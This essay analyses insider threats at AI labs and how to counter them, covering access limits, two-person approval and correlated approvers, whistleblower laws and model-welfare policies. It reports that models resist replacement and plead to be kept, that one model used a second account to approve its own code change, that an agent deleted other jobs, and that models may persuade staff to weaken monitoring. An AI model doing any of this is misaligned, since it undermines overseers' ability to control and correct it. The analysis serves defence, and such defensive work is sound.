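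Title VII also has an exception for jobs with federal security requirements. If Congress created the clearances that Gekker and colleagues propose, a lab would face less legal risk in rejecting someone who failed to get one than in rejecting someone based on its own test of belief.

British law protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. The usual test comes from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), in which an employee argued that he had lost his job because of his belief in man-made climate change. To qualify, a belief must

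- be genuine;
- be a belief, not just an opinion based on the information currently available;
- concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behavior;
- be cogent, serious, cohesive and important;
- be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and the rights of others.

In 2020 a British employment tribunal decided that ethical veganism is a philosophical belief protected by equality law. The view that AI systems deserve moral consideration also extends moral concern beyond humans, and could well be protected too. A forecast that AI will cure cancer by 2030 would probably not be, because a protected belief must be more than an opinion based on current information. A protected belief must also be worthy of respect in a democratic society. Successionism might fail that requirement if it means accepting human extinction, although British judges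 have since held that only extreme views such as Nazism fail it.

A protected belief does not excuse misconduct. A British lab could dismiss an engineer for secretly switching off a monitor, whatever the engineer's reason, as long as it would dismiss anyone else who did the same.

### Screening for a few high-access roles

The case for screening is strongest for the few people who could cause a disaster on their own. Suppose 60 of the lab's 3,000 employees can copy the model weights, and 18 of them hold the risky view. The lab could swap those 18 with colleagues who do not hold it, without dismissing anyone. On average, it would take 550 such swaps to prevent one theft. At $200,000 per swap, that would cost $110 million, while Gekker and colleagues estimate that model weights could be worth billions.

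That argument depends heavily on believers being five times as risky as their colleagues. If they were only twice as risky, preventing a theft would take 1,300 swaps and cost $260 million. If they were no riskier, the swaps would not reduce the risk of theft. Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights would protect against all 60, including the 42 who do not hold the view.

A lab would also have to choose which beliefs to screen for, and its executives are likely to consider their own harmless. A company run by accelerationists might worry about staff who fear AI, while one that takes AI welfare seriously might worry about accelerationists. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 seem to have been worried about AI rather than sympathetic to it, so a test for sympathy would probably have missed them.

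A lab that screens staff for their beliefs could also lose some of its most careful people. Joe Carlsmith, for example, thinks AI systems may have moral status but also warns of the danger from rogue AIs. Staff who have thought hard about what might be wrong with a control may be the most likely to notice that it is failing. If they expect to lose access because of their opinions, they may leave or keep quiet. Keeping quiet is worse for security, because they still have the same beliefs and access but the lab no longer hears their objections.

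A lab can ask about conduct instead of beliefs. EASI Consult recommended that adjudicators look at how people with competing loyalties have handled past conflicts between those loyalties. The same review described two studies in which students who felt a moral obligation not to cheat were less likely to intend to cheat, even after researchers accounted for their other attitudes. If lab staff are similar, their feelings about breaking rules may matter more than their feelings about AI.

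An interviewer could therefore ask every candidate for the 60 roles about a time when they thought a rule was seriously wrong and what they did about it. Candidates could lie about this too, but former colleagues can confirm whether someone argued, resigned or quietly ignored the rule.

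## Limiting what one convinced person can do

An interviewer can misjudge a candidate, and an employee's views can change after hiring. A lab can also arrange its work so that one person acting alone cannot do much harm, as banks do by requiring two people to open a vault. Such measures lower P(failure), the chance that nothing stops a secret act, without anyone having to ask what an employee believes.

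### Access, approval, duties and records

The simplest measure is to give fewer people access. If a lab cuts the number of employees who can copy the model weights from 60 to 15, only a quarter as many people could act on an argument for stealing them. Most researchers need to run a model but don't need a copy of it. In October 2024 plans that are still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) proposed research tools that work without direct access to the weights. It also planned to replace permanent access with temporary access limited to what each task requires.

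Labs can easily undercount the people with access. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 outside contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models used them without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Only the contractors' own employers had vetted them, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's disclosures. A few contractors also exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, though nobody took any model weights (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Delaney and colleagues want labs to tell regulators how many employees and contractors hold each kind of access, including to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable.

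Two-person authorization prevents an employee from taking a sensitive action without someone else's approval. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed a rule that a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights. Under this rule, an employee who has spent weeks discussing a model's suffering with the model must justify the request to a colleague who has not. The lab also has to make sure that the approver is another human. In a UK government test in July 2026, a model on the live internet used a second account under its control to approve its own code change.

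Separation of duties divides a process so that no one person controls all of it. One person might write a safety test, another score it, and a third decide whether to release the model. If an engineer softened the test out of sympathy, the scorer might notice. This helps with gradual changes that nobody would think to submit for approval.

Records help only if the people they describe cannot alter them or turn them off. In one accident at Anthropic, the setting that switched off the biological filters for contractors also switched off the record of what the filters would have caught. But Anthropic had kept transcripts of conversations separately, so it could search them afterward. It found no evidence of concerning misuse.

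In the other case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started more agents, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic thinks that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but, as ai.rud.is points out, the company cannot confirm this because no record exists. If an insider had deleted the jobs, Anthropic would have had the same trouble telling sabotage from a mistake.

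### What labs promise about insiders

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out five levels of security. A lab at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. A lab at the fourth, SL4, could probably stop most routine operations by the leading state hacking groups. Nevo's team advised labs to keep weights on fewer systems, give fewer people access and set up insider threat programs.

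Nevo is also a senior author of the 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues, in which experts ranked two hardware protections among their top ten priorities. Confidential computing keeps the weights shielded inside secure hardware even while the model is running, and a tamper-proof module would guard them against theft. Both could reduce how many people can copy the weights.

Labs promise less than this today. Anthropic applies a tier of protection called ASL-3 to its strongest models. Since May 2025, that tier has excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as anyone compromised by a state, from the threats it covers. Before then, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". People often describe ASL-3 as covering basic insiders but not highly sophisticated ones, which understates the current exclusion.

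In its February 2026 report, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so an ordinary engineer who works with the weights and becomes convinced that they should be public would count. Anthropic's controls still apply to that engineer, but the company does not claim they would be enough. It kept this exclusion for sophisticated insiders in its August 2026 report and added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard.

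The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the 2025 change. ASL-3 addresses a biological threat that involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought they were more likely to get one by jailbreaking the public version than through theft. It added that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. This reasoning is weakest when the thief is ideologically motivated. A spy might keep stolen weights for one government, but an employee who believes that weights should be free would publish them, and could supply all those users alone.

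The current policy also contains a much stronger standard, but only as a recommendation to the whole industry. Once models can replace a lab's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic thinks that even malicious employees with the most access should get little help in causing a catastrophe. Labs would need restrictions on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", and security roughly at RAND's SL4. Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI systems to search them for worrying behavior by staff and by other AI systems.

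Other promises are less specific. OpenAI's 2025 framework, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, requires safeguards to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". The passage they cite from Google DeepMind concerns the separate danger of models that undermine human control. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to protect against insider threats. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use and to follow their own plans, but set no minimum standard for those plans.

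Delaney and colleagues recommend that labs report the details of their insider defenses to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit those details. An outside assessor who sees only the public documents therefore cannot tell whether a lab's two-person rule covers every copy of the weights or only some.

### When both approvers share a conviction

A two-person rule works best when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each has a 1% chance of approving a harmful request. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both approve is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If their decisions are correlated, the chance is

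P(both approve) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is each person's chance of approving and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their decisions, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. The first term is the chance that both approve by coincidence. The second is the extra chance that comes from their tendency to err together. In that term, *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of one person's yes-or-no decision, and multiplying it by *ρ* gives the covariance, the part that the two decisions have in common.

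With a correlation of 0.2, the chance that both people approve is 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00208, or about 1 in 480. The chance jumps because, once the first person has approved, the probability that the second will too is *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*), which is about 21% instead of 1%.

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Chance the second approves once the first has | Chance both approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
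| 0.05 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 1 in 480 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published a measurement of either quantity for lab staff. But a correlation of 0.2 can arise without the approvers conspiring or even talking to each other. Suppose one harmful request in 100 comes with an argument that appeals to a conviction both approvers hold, and each has a 45% chance of approving it. Each approves the other 99 only about 0.56% of the time. Each person still approves 1% of harmful requests overall, but both approve about 1 in 490.

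Hiring for mission can raise the correlation in this way. Employees who joined a company because they accept the same premises will tend to find the same arguments convincing, so an argument that convinces one approver will probably convince the other. These employees may also be more careful than average, but that might not offset the higher correlation. If hiring for mission cut each person's chance of approving a harmful request from 1% to 0.5% but raised the correlation from 0 to 0.2, the chance that both approve would be about 1 in 980, up from 1 in 10,000.

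Adding another approver who shares the conviction helps less than replacing one with someone who doesn't. In the example with the appealing argument, a third approver who shared the conviction would lower the chance only to about 1 in 1,100. Replacing the second approver with someone the argument does not affect, who approves 1% of all harmful requests, would lower it to 1 in 10,000.

A lab can look for an approver who doesn't share the requester's ideology without testing anyone's beliefs. It can require someone from a different team, with a different manager, and choose that person itself rather than letting the requester choose. A small company where everyone has read the same essays may need an approver from outside.

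### When leaders weaken a control officially

None of these measures stops someone who has the authority to change the rules. Suppose a model persuades a chief executive that monitoring is cruel, or an investor persuades her that it is too slow. She orders less of it, two employees approve the change as instructed, and the log records an authorized decision. An insider threat program is designed to catch people who misuse their access, and nobody in this case has misused theirs. She may also be right, because some controls are useless. An assessor therefore has to judge both the reasons for the change and how the company made it.

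Anthropic publicly loosened its commitments in February 2026. It had previously promised enough protection to keep the risks from its models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Its new policy separated the company's plans from more ambitious recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic said of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic said that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. This reason is based on competition between companies, not on the interests of AI systems.

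The company also took on new duties. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with safety goals that it grades itself against. It still promises to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when all its main competitors have strong protections.

The change weakens one purpose of such policies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a first-person account by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains that one aim was to make companies work urgently on protections by having them declare in advance which models would be unsafe without those protections. A company has less reason for urgency if it can proceed because of what its rivals are doing. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research group, prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. But it also worries that other companies will use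 the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic's argument may well be correct, but it depends on a prediction about competitors that its staff cannot easily check. Someone could also use it against almost any burdensome control. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that companies sometimes have good reason to relax a rule, since rules that nobody can ever relax would have to be lenient from the start. But he wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when the rule is about to affect a decision.

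### Boards and outside auditors

A board can stop a bad decision before it takes effect. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy propose changes to it. The changes need approval from the board, which must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. However, directors get much of their information about the risks from the executives whose proposal they are judging. If the directors also joined because they believe in the company's mission, they may tend to decide the same way as the executives, as two engineers who share that belief might.

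Outside reviewers are more independent but have less power. Under Anthropic's rules, they may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. They see a nearly complete version of the risk report and publish their criticisms, but they cannot block anything. A full review is required only if the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can request one in other cases, but had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi, who thinks it should next time.

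Anthropic commissions a roughly annual review of whether it has followed its own procedures. That review could catch an executive who ignored a rule, but not one who weakened the rule through the proper process. To catch the second, an auditor has to compare the new rule with the old one and decide whether the company's reasons justify the difference.

Auditors can also test whether a control works. In early 2026 an employee of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI use and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked better methods for auditing AI companies seventh in importance. Three of the paper's authors work for a firm that sells such audits, a conflict of interest they disclose.

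A lab could combine the two remedies by having an outsider examine any proposal to loosen a control and giving the board the findings before it votes. The board would then hear from someone other than the executives, early enough for any criticism to change the decision. Anthropic has said it will try to move toward completing outside reviews of its risk reports before the board reviews them.

Restricting access can make it harder for staff to check their leaders. Anthropic had promised to share fully unredacted risk reports with all regular staff. In July 2026 it reduced that commitment to at least 200 employees, explaining that some of the information was sensitive enough to restrict further as the company grew. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it leaves fewer people able to notice important omissions from the public version and raise concerns about them.

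### The cost in speed and trust

| Measure | Cost in speed | Cost in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Work waits when the right person is away | Researchers may resent losing access they used to have |
| Two-person authorization | Every request interrupts a colleague | Low if it also applies to executives |
| Separation of duties | Handovers take time, and the person who knows a test best cannot run all of it | Staff may feel that the lab suspects them of cheating |
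| Protected records | Low for most staff, though someone has to review the records | High if staff think managers read everything |
| Board approval | Days or weeks for each major change | Executives lose some discretion |
| Outside review | About 30 days under Anthropic's rules | The company has to show its secrets to strangers |

Two-person authorization takes a lot of staff time if a lab uses it for everything. If staff make 200 requests a week and a colleague spends ten minutes checking each one, approvals take about 33 hours, nearly a full-time job. Approvers who see 200 harmless requests a week may also stop reading them carefully, which raises *p* for both people. A lab gets more protection by reserving the rule for actions that are dangerous or hard to undo, such as copying weights or switching off a monitor.

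Keeping records of employees' work can conflict with privacy, including that of customers. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a fairly small minority of employees had opted out of its automated monitoring of AI coding work, some because they handled user data that the monitor could not yet protect adequately. A lab could reduce such gaps in monitoring by storing sensitive records where neither the employee nor their manager can read them, and opening them only for investigations approved by someone outside the team.

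## Handling dissent and early warning signs

An employee who concludes that a control is wrong can keep quiet, object openly or break the control in secret. Two-person authorization and protected records make secret violations harder. A lab can also encourage open objections by taking them seriously and not punishing the people who raise them.

### Why a hearing might prevent a secret act

Imagine an employee who weighs only the likely results of each option. She prefers objecting to acting in secret if

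*qV* − *c* > *sV* − *k*

where *V* is how much she values the change, *q* is the chance that objecting achieves it, and *c* is what objecting costs her. The chance that a secret act achieves the change is *s*, and *k* is the cost of acting secretly, including the risk of punishment and her discomfort at deceiving colleagues. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | Objecting | Acting in secret | She prefers to |
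|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting is safe | 20% × 100 − 5 = 15 | 50% × 100 − 40 = 10 | Object |
| Objecting damages her career | 20% × 100 − 25 = −5 | 50% × 100 − 40 = 10 | Act in secret |
| Objecting is safe, but she cares twice as much | 20% × 200 − 5 = 35 | 50% × 200 − 40 = 60 | Act in secret |
| She cares twice as much, and managers listen more | 40% × 200 − 5 = 75 | 50% × 200 − 40 = 60 | Object |
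| She cares twice as much, and controls are better | 20% × 200 − 5 = 35 | 25% × 200 − 40 = 10 | Object |

In the second row, she acts in secret because she fears for her career, so protecting people who object would help. In the third row, she cares so much that the risk to herself matters less to her than which option is more likely to work. A complaints channel that is perfectly safe but never changes anything would therefore do little to restrain the most committed employees.

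Real people are less calculating, and many would never deceive an employer, whatever their chances of success. Someone who objects and loses can also act in secret afterward, although her colleagues would then know her views. Blake Lemoine objected openly at Google, whereas Ana Montes grew more guarded about her views and went on spying for Cuba, but nobody knows what either would have done if given a better or worse hearing.

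### What research on insiders has found

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute have studied whether "positive incentives" reduce insider threats. The term covers practices that make employees want to act in their employer's interest, such as fair treatment and supportive managers, rather than monitoring and punishment. None of this research focuses on AI labs or ideological insiders.

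In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore, Perl and colleagues began with three disgruntled insiders who had deliberately harmed their employers. They used public information to rate each insider's engagement at work, support from the organization and closeness to coworkers. Support was poor in all three cases, engagement in two and relations with coworkers in only one. But people who are disgruntled with an employer will nearly always feel unsupported by it, so choosing disgruntled insiders made the finding about support likely.

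They then surveyed insider threat professionals, one per organization, and received 23 usable responses. Each estimated how supported and fairly treated their organization's employees felt, and how often those employees committed computer-related theft or sabotage. On five-point scales, organizations that scored one point higher on support scored about 1.04 points lower on misbehavior (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71). For fairness, the difference was only 0.35 points (0.12 to 0.78). The fairness questions are more relevant to dissent because they cover whether employees have a voice in decisions and can appeal them.

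Both ratings in each comparison came from the same person, so a pessimist may have rated everything badly. Misbehavior could also make staff feel unsupported, for example if a theft leads to a crackdown. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their sample cannot represent organizations in general and that they have not shown cause and effect.

They also simulated an organization of about 1,000 people. At any time about 150 were disgruntled, and each of those had a 0.2% chance per year of causing an incident:

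150 × 0.002 × 20 years = 6 incidents

In the simulation, the number of incidents fell by half when employees became dissatisfied half as often and dissatisfied ones recovered 50% more often. However, the simulation assumes that only disgruntled employees attack, so raising satisfaction was bound to help. It leaves out engineers who like their jobs and managers but might attack out of pity for an AI model.

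A later article, *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, describes a follow-up survey of the same professional group. Members worried that relying too heavily on monitoring and rules would undermine trust and drive away valuable staff. These informed opinions about side effects do not show that fewer incidents happen where managers are supportive. The article presents the accumulated evidence as convincing enough to act on. Martin and Mercer (2025) are more cautious about the whole field, writing in *I'm Sorry Dave* that many personnel security practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence".

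Much more data exists on internal reporting of ordinary corporate misconduct, such as harassment and theft. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzes nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Stubben and Welch's 2018 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, summarizes an earlier version of the study. Companies where use of the reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

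Better-governed companies also used their systems more, which could explain part of the difference. The study did not measure secret sabotage, and it found no link between internal reports and reports to regulators. A lab therefore has no reason to expect that an active internal channel will either encourage staff to report to regulators or keep them from doing so.

### Routes for raising a concern

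Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. The company backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion piece in favor of stronger laws. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

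Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy let staff report breaches anonymously. In it, the company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned some of this into law. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, and reports it. The employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee monthly on the investigation, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, though they need not share a report with an officer or director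 it accuses.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this could mean a large share of a lab's staff or only a few members of its safety team, and that contractors are probably excluded. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The labor commissioner can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, although the employee can also sue.

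Any employee, covered or not, can report a violation of the law itself, which could matter if a model manipulates staff. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* defines critical safety incidents to include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer must report such an incident to the state within 15 days, and an employee could report a failure to do so.

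Someone who thinks a lab is mistreating a model has no comparable protection, because SB 53 requires the reported danger to be to the public. The law's list of who can receive protected reports also leaves out journalists and outside safety organizations. An employee with this concern therefore depends almost entirely on the lab's willingness to listen.

Illinois will apply similar whistleblower rules from January 1, 2027. Like California's existing law, they require an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents these as going beyond California's approach. Staff in Illinois will also be able to use the state Attorney General's workplace hotline.

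New York removed the whistleblower section from its RAISE Act before the law took effect, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. But New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it covers contractors and reports of serious danger to even one person. An assessor who read only the RAISE Act would underestimate the protection in New York.

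No federal whistleblower law was written specifically for staff at private AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Both proposals were still pending that August, according to Sayidali and colleagues. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three broader AI bills were before Congress in early December, and none would override stronger state laws.

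Even under a good law, staff can be unsure whether they are safe from retaliation. OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection and gave another reason, which she disputes. SB 53 is meant to make such disputes easier to resolve. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

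### Policies that answer concern for models

A lab can also address the concern itself. Anthropic announced a research program on model welfare in April 2025, and that August it gave two Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences about future models, but it did not commit to acting on them.

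Anthropic gave several reasons for the policy besides welfare. Some users value particular models, and researchers may want to study old ones. In tests, some Claude models had also misbehaved when they faced replacement. A company that thought models had no feelings could adopt the same policy for these other reasons.

Such a policy may remove a motive for smuggling out a model's weights, since employees don't need to save them from deletion if the company is keeping them anyway. It also gives employees who think a model's wishes matter an official place to record them.

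The policy may instead make the belief that motivates a rescue seem more credible. Interviewing a model about its preferences suggests that it may have preferences worth respecting. An employee could reason that the company has admitted the model matters and is now ignoring what it wants. Preserving models also means the lab has more weights to guard for as long as the lab exists.

Both effects could happen at once. If the policy raised the share of staff who think models matter morally from 20% to 30%, each believer's chance of acting secretly would have to fall by a third for the risk from this group to stay the same. No one has published a measurement of either effect, but researchers could study part of the question by having half the participants in a persuasion experiment read the policy before a model pleads with them.

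A policy of preserving model weights seems most likely to reassure staff who fear that a model will be deleted. It does nothing for someone who objects to monitoring or retraining, and a promise to preserve released models may not cover an experimental version that an engineer has grown attached to.

### Conduct that justifies a question

How staff handle security is a better warning sign than their opinions about AI. Each sign in the table is an action, and each often has an innocent explanation.

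| Sign | Example at a lab | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed contact with a model or group | Deleting records of work conversations with a model, or hiding an outside group's request for internal information | Embarrassment, or a lawful report to a regulator |
| Seeking access without need | Asking to copy model weights when the job only involves running the model | A new project, or a misunderstanding about the job |
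| Repeated breaches of rules | Skipping required logs again after a reminder | A deadline, or a rule that makes the work impossible |

The list does not include talking to a model for hours or joining a campaign for AI rights. The important word in the first row is "concealed", but the lab has to be careful even when an employee conceals something. An employee who secretly contacts the Attorney General may be exercising a legal right, and investigating that person for it could be retaliation.

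In *Control & Computer Security*, a recorded conversation, the retired FBI agent Steve Kelly says that most minor violations come from people "trying to get the job done". Suppose, for example, that three of a lab's 3,000 employees would secretly break a control, and that a warning sign appears in 60% of such people but only 2% of everyone else. It would appear in about two of the three and 60 harmless colleagues, so only about 3% of the people who showed it would be dangerous.

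A second sign, equally common and unrelated to the first, would raise that figure to about 47%. The true figure would be lower because the signs are often related. For example, an engineer facing a deadline may both ask for extra access and skip the logs. One sign justifies a polite question, and several that the person cannot explain may justify an investigation.

Some dangerous employees will show no warning signs. Wilder (2017), in *Why Spy Now?*, notes that colleagues may not see the crisis that precedes a betrayal, as when someone hides a lasting rage over a perceived slight. Kelly recommends that the team looking for insiders be somewhat independent of the security department, to avoid conflicts of interest. At a lab, this independence would also help if the person showing the signs were a senior executive.

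### An engineer asks to keep a model

Suppose an engineer is helping to retire an internal model that her company plans to delete. During a final test, the model outputs a plea to be kept. She tells her manager she thinks the company should keep it. She has broken no rule, and she has access to the model's weights as part of her job.

In a proportionate response, the manager thanks her and asks whether she wants to store the weights, keep the model running or publish it, since these are different requests. He postpones the deletion for two weeks because it can't be undone and storage costs little. A colleague from another team repeats the test with different wording, including a version that presents retirement as welcome. If the model's answers follow whatever the question implies, its plea to be kept is poor evidence of a stable preference.

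When an employee objects to retiring a model, someone outside her team decides how to respond, gives her written reasons and tells her how to appeal. The company might store the weights under its usual protections but refuse to keep the model running. It lets a colleague take over the retirement work if she would rather not do it. Her access otherwise stays the same, and nobody puts her opinion in a security file. Two-person authorization for copying weights already applies to everyone, so the company does not need to trust her more or less than before.

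If she later asks for access to another model's weights without a work reason, the manager asks why, as he would with anyone. If the explanation does not hold up, he refers the request to the insider threat team, along with any evidence in her favor. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* recommends that investigators look for evidence both for and against their suspicion, and that employers combine penalties with a confidential grievance procedure.

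The manager overreacts and reports her to security the same afternoon. Security suspends her access, reads months of her conversations and tells her team that a model has compromised her. She had followed the rules and now has a reason to resent the company. *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?* (2024) describes how disciplinary action can make a disgruntled employee more disgruntled, which fits the later stages of the critical path model.

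Kelly says it would be highly unusual for security to test an employee with a fake approach from an AI rights group without reasonable suspicion of that particular person, and an openly stated opinion is not grounds for such suspicion.

When a lab handles an employee's dissent badly, her colleagues stop raising objections in meetings and file fewer reports through the internal channel, even though the lab has not changed the controls they disliked. Managers may mistake this silence for agreement. An anonymous survey that asks whether staff would report a control they thought was wrong can help managers tell the difference.

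In the neglect case, the manager says "interesting" and forgets about the engineer's message. She writes again a week later and gets no answer. She then asks a colleague to approve a copy of the weights for a "backup", though backups are not part of her job, and twice leaves a required log blank. The colleague refuses but tells nobody, and the manager assumes she forgot to fill in the log.

In the records, this failure appears as an unanswered objection followed by changes in conduct that nobody has asked about. The company could catch it early by giving each objection a named owner and a reply date, and by sending overdue ones to a more senior manager. It should still answer the employee's original question, even if it also has to investigate the request for a copy.
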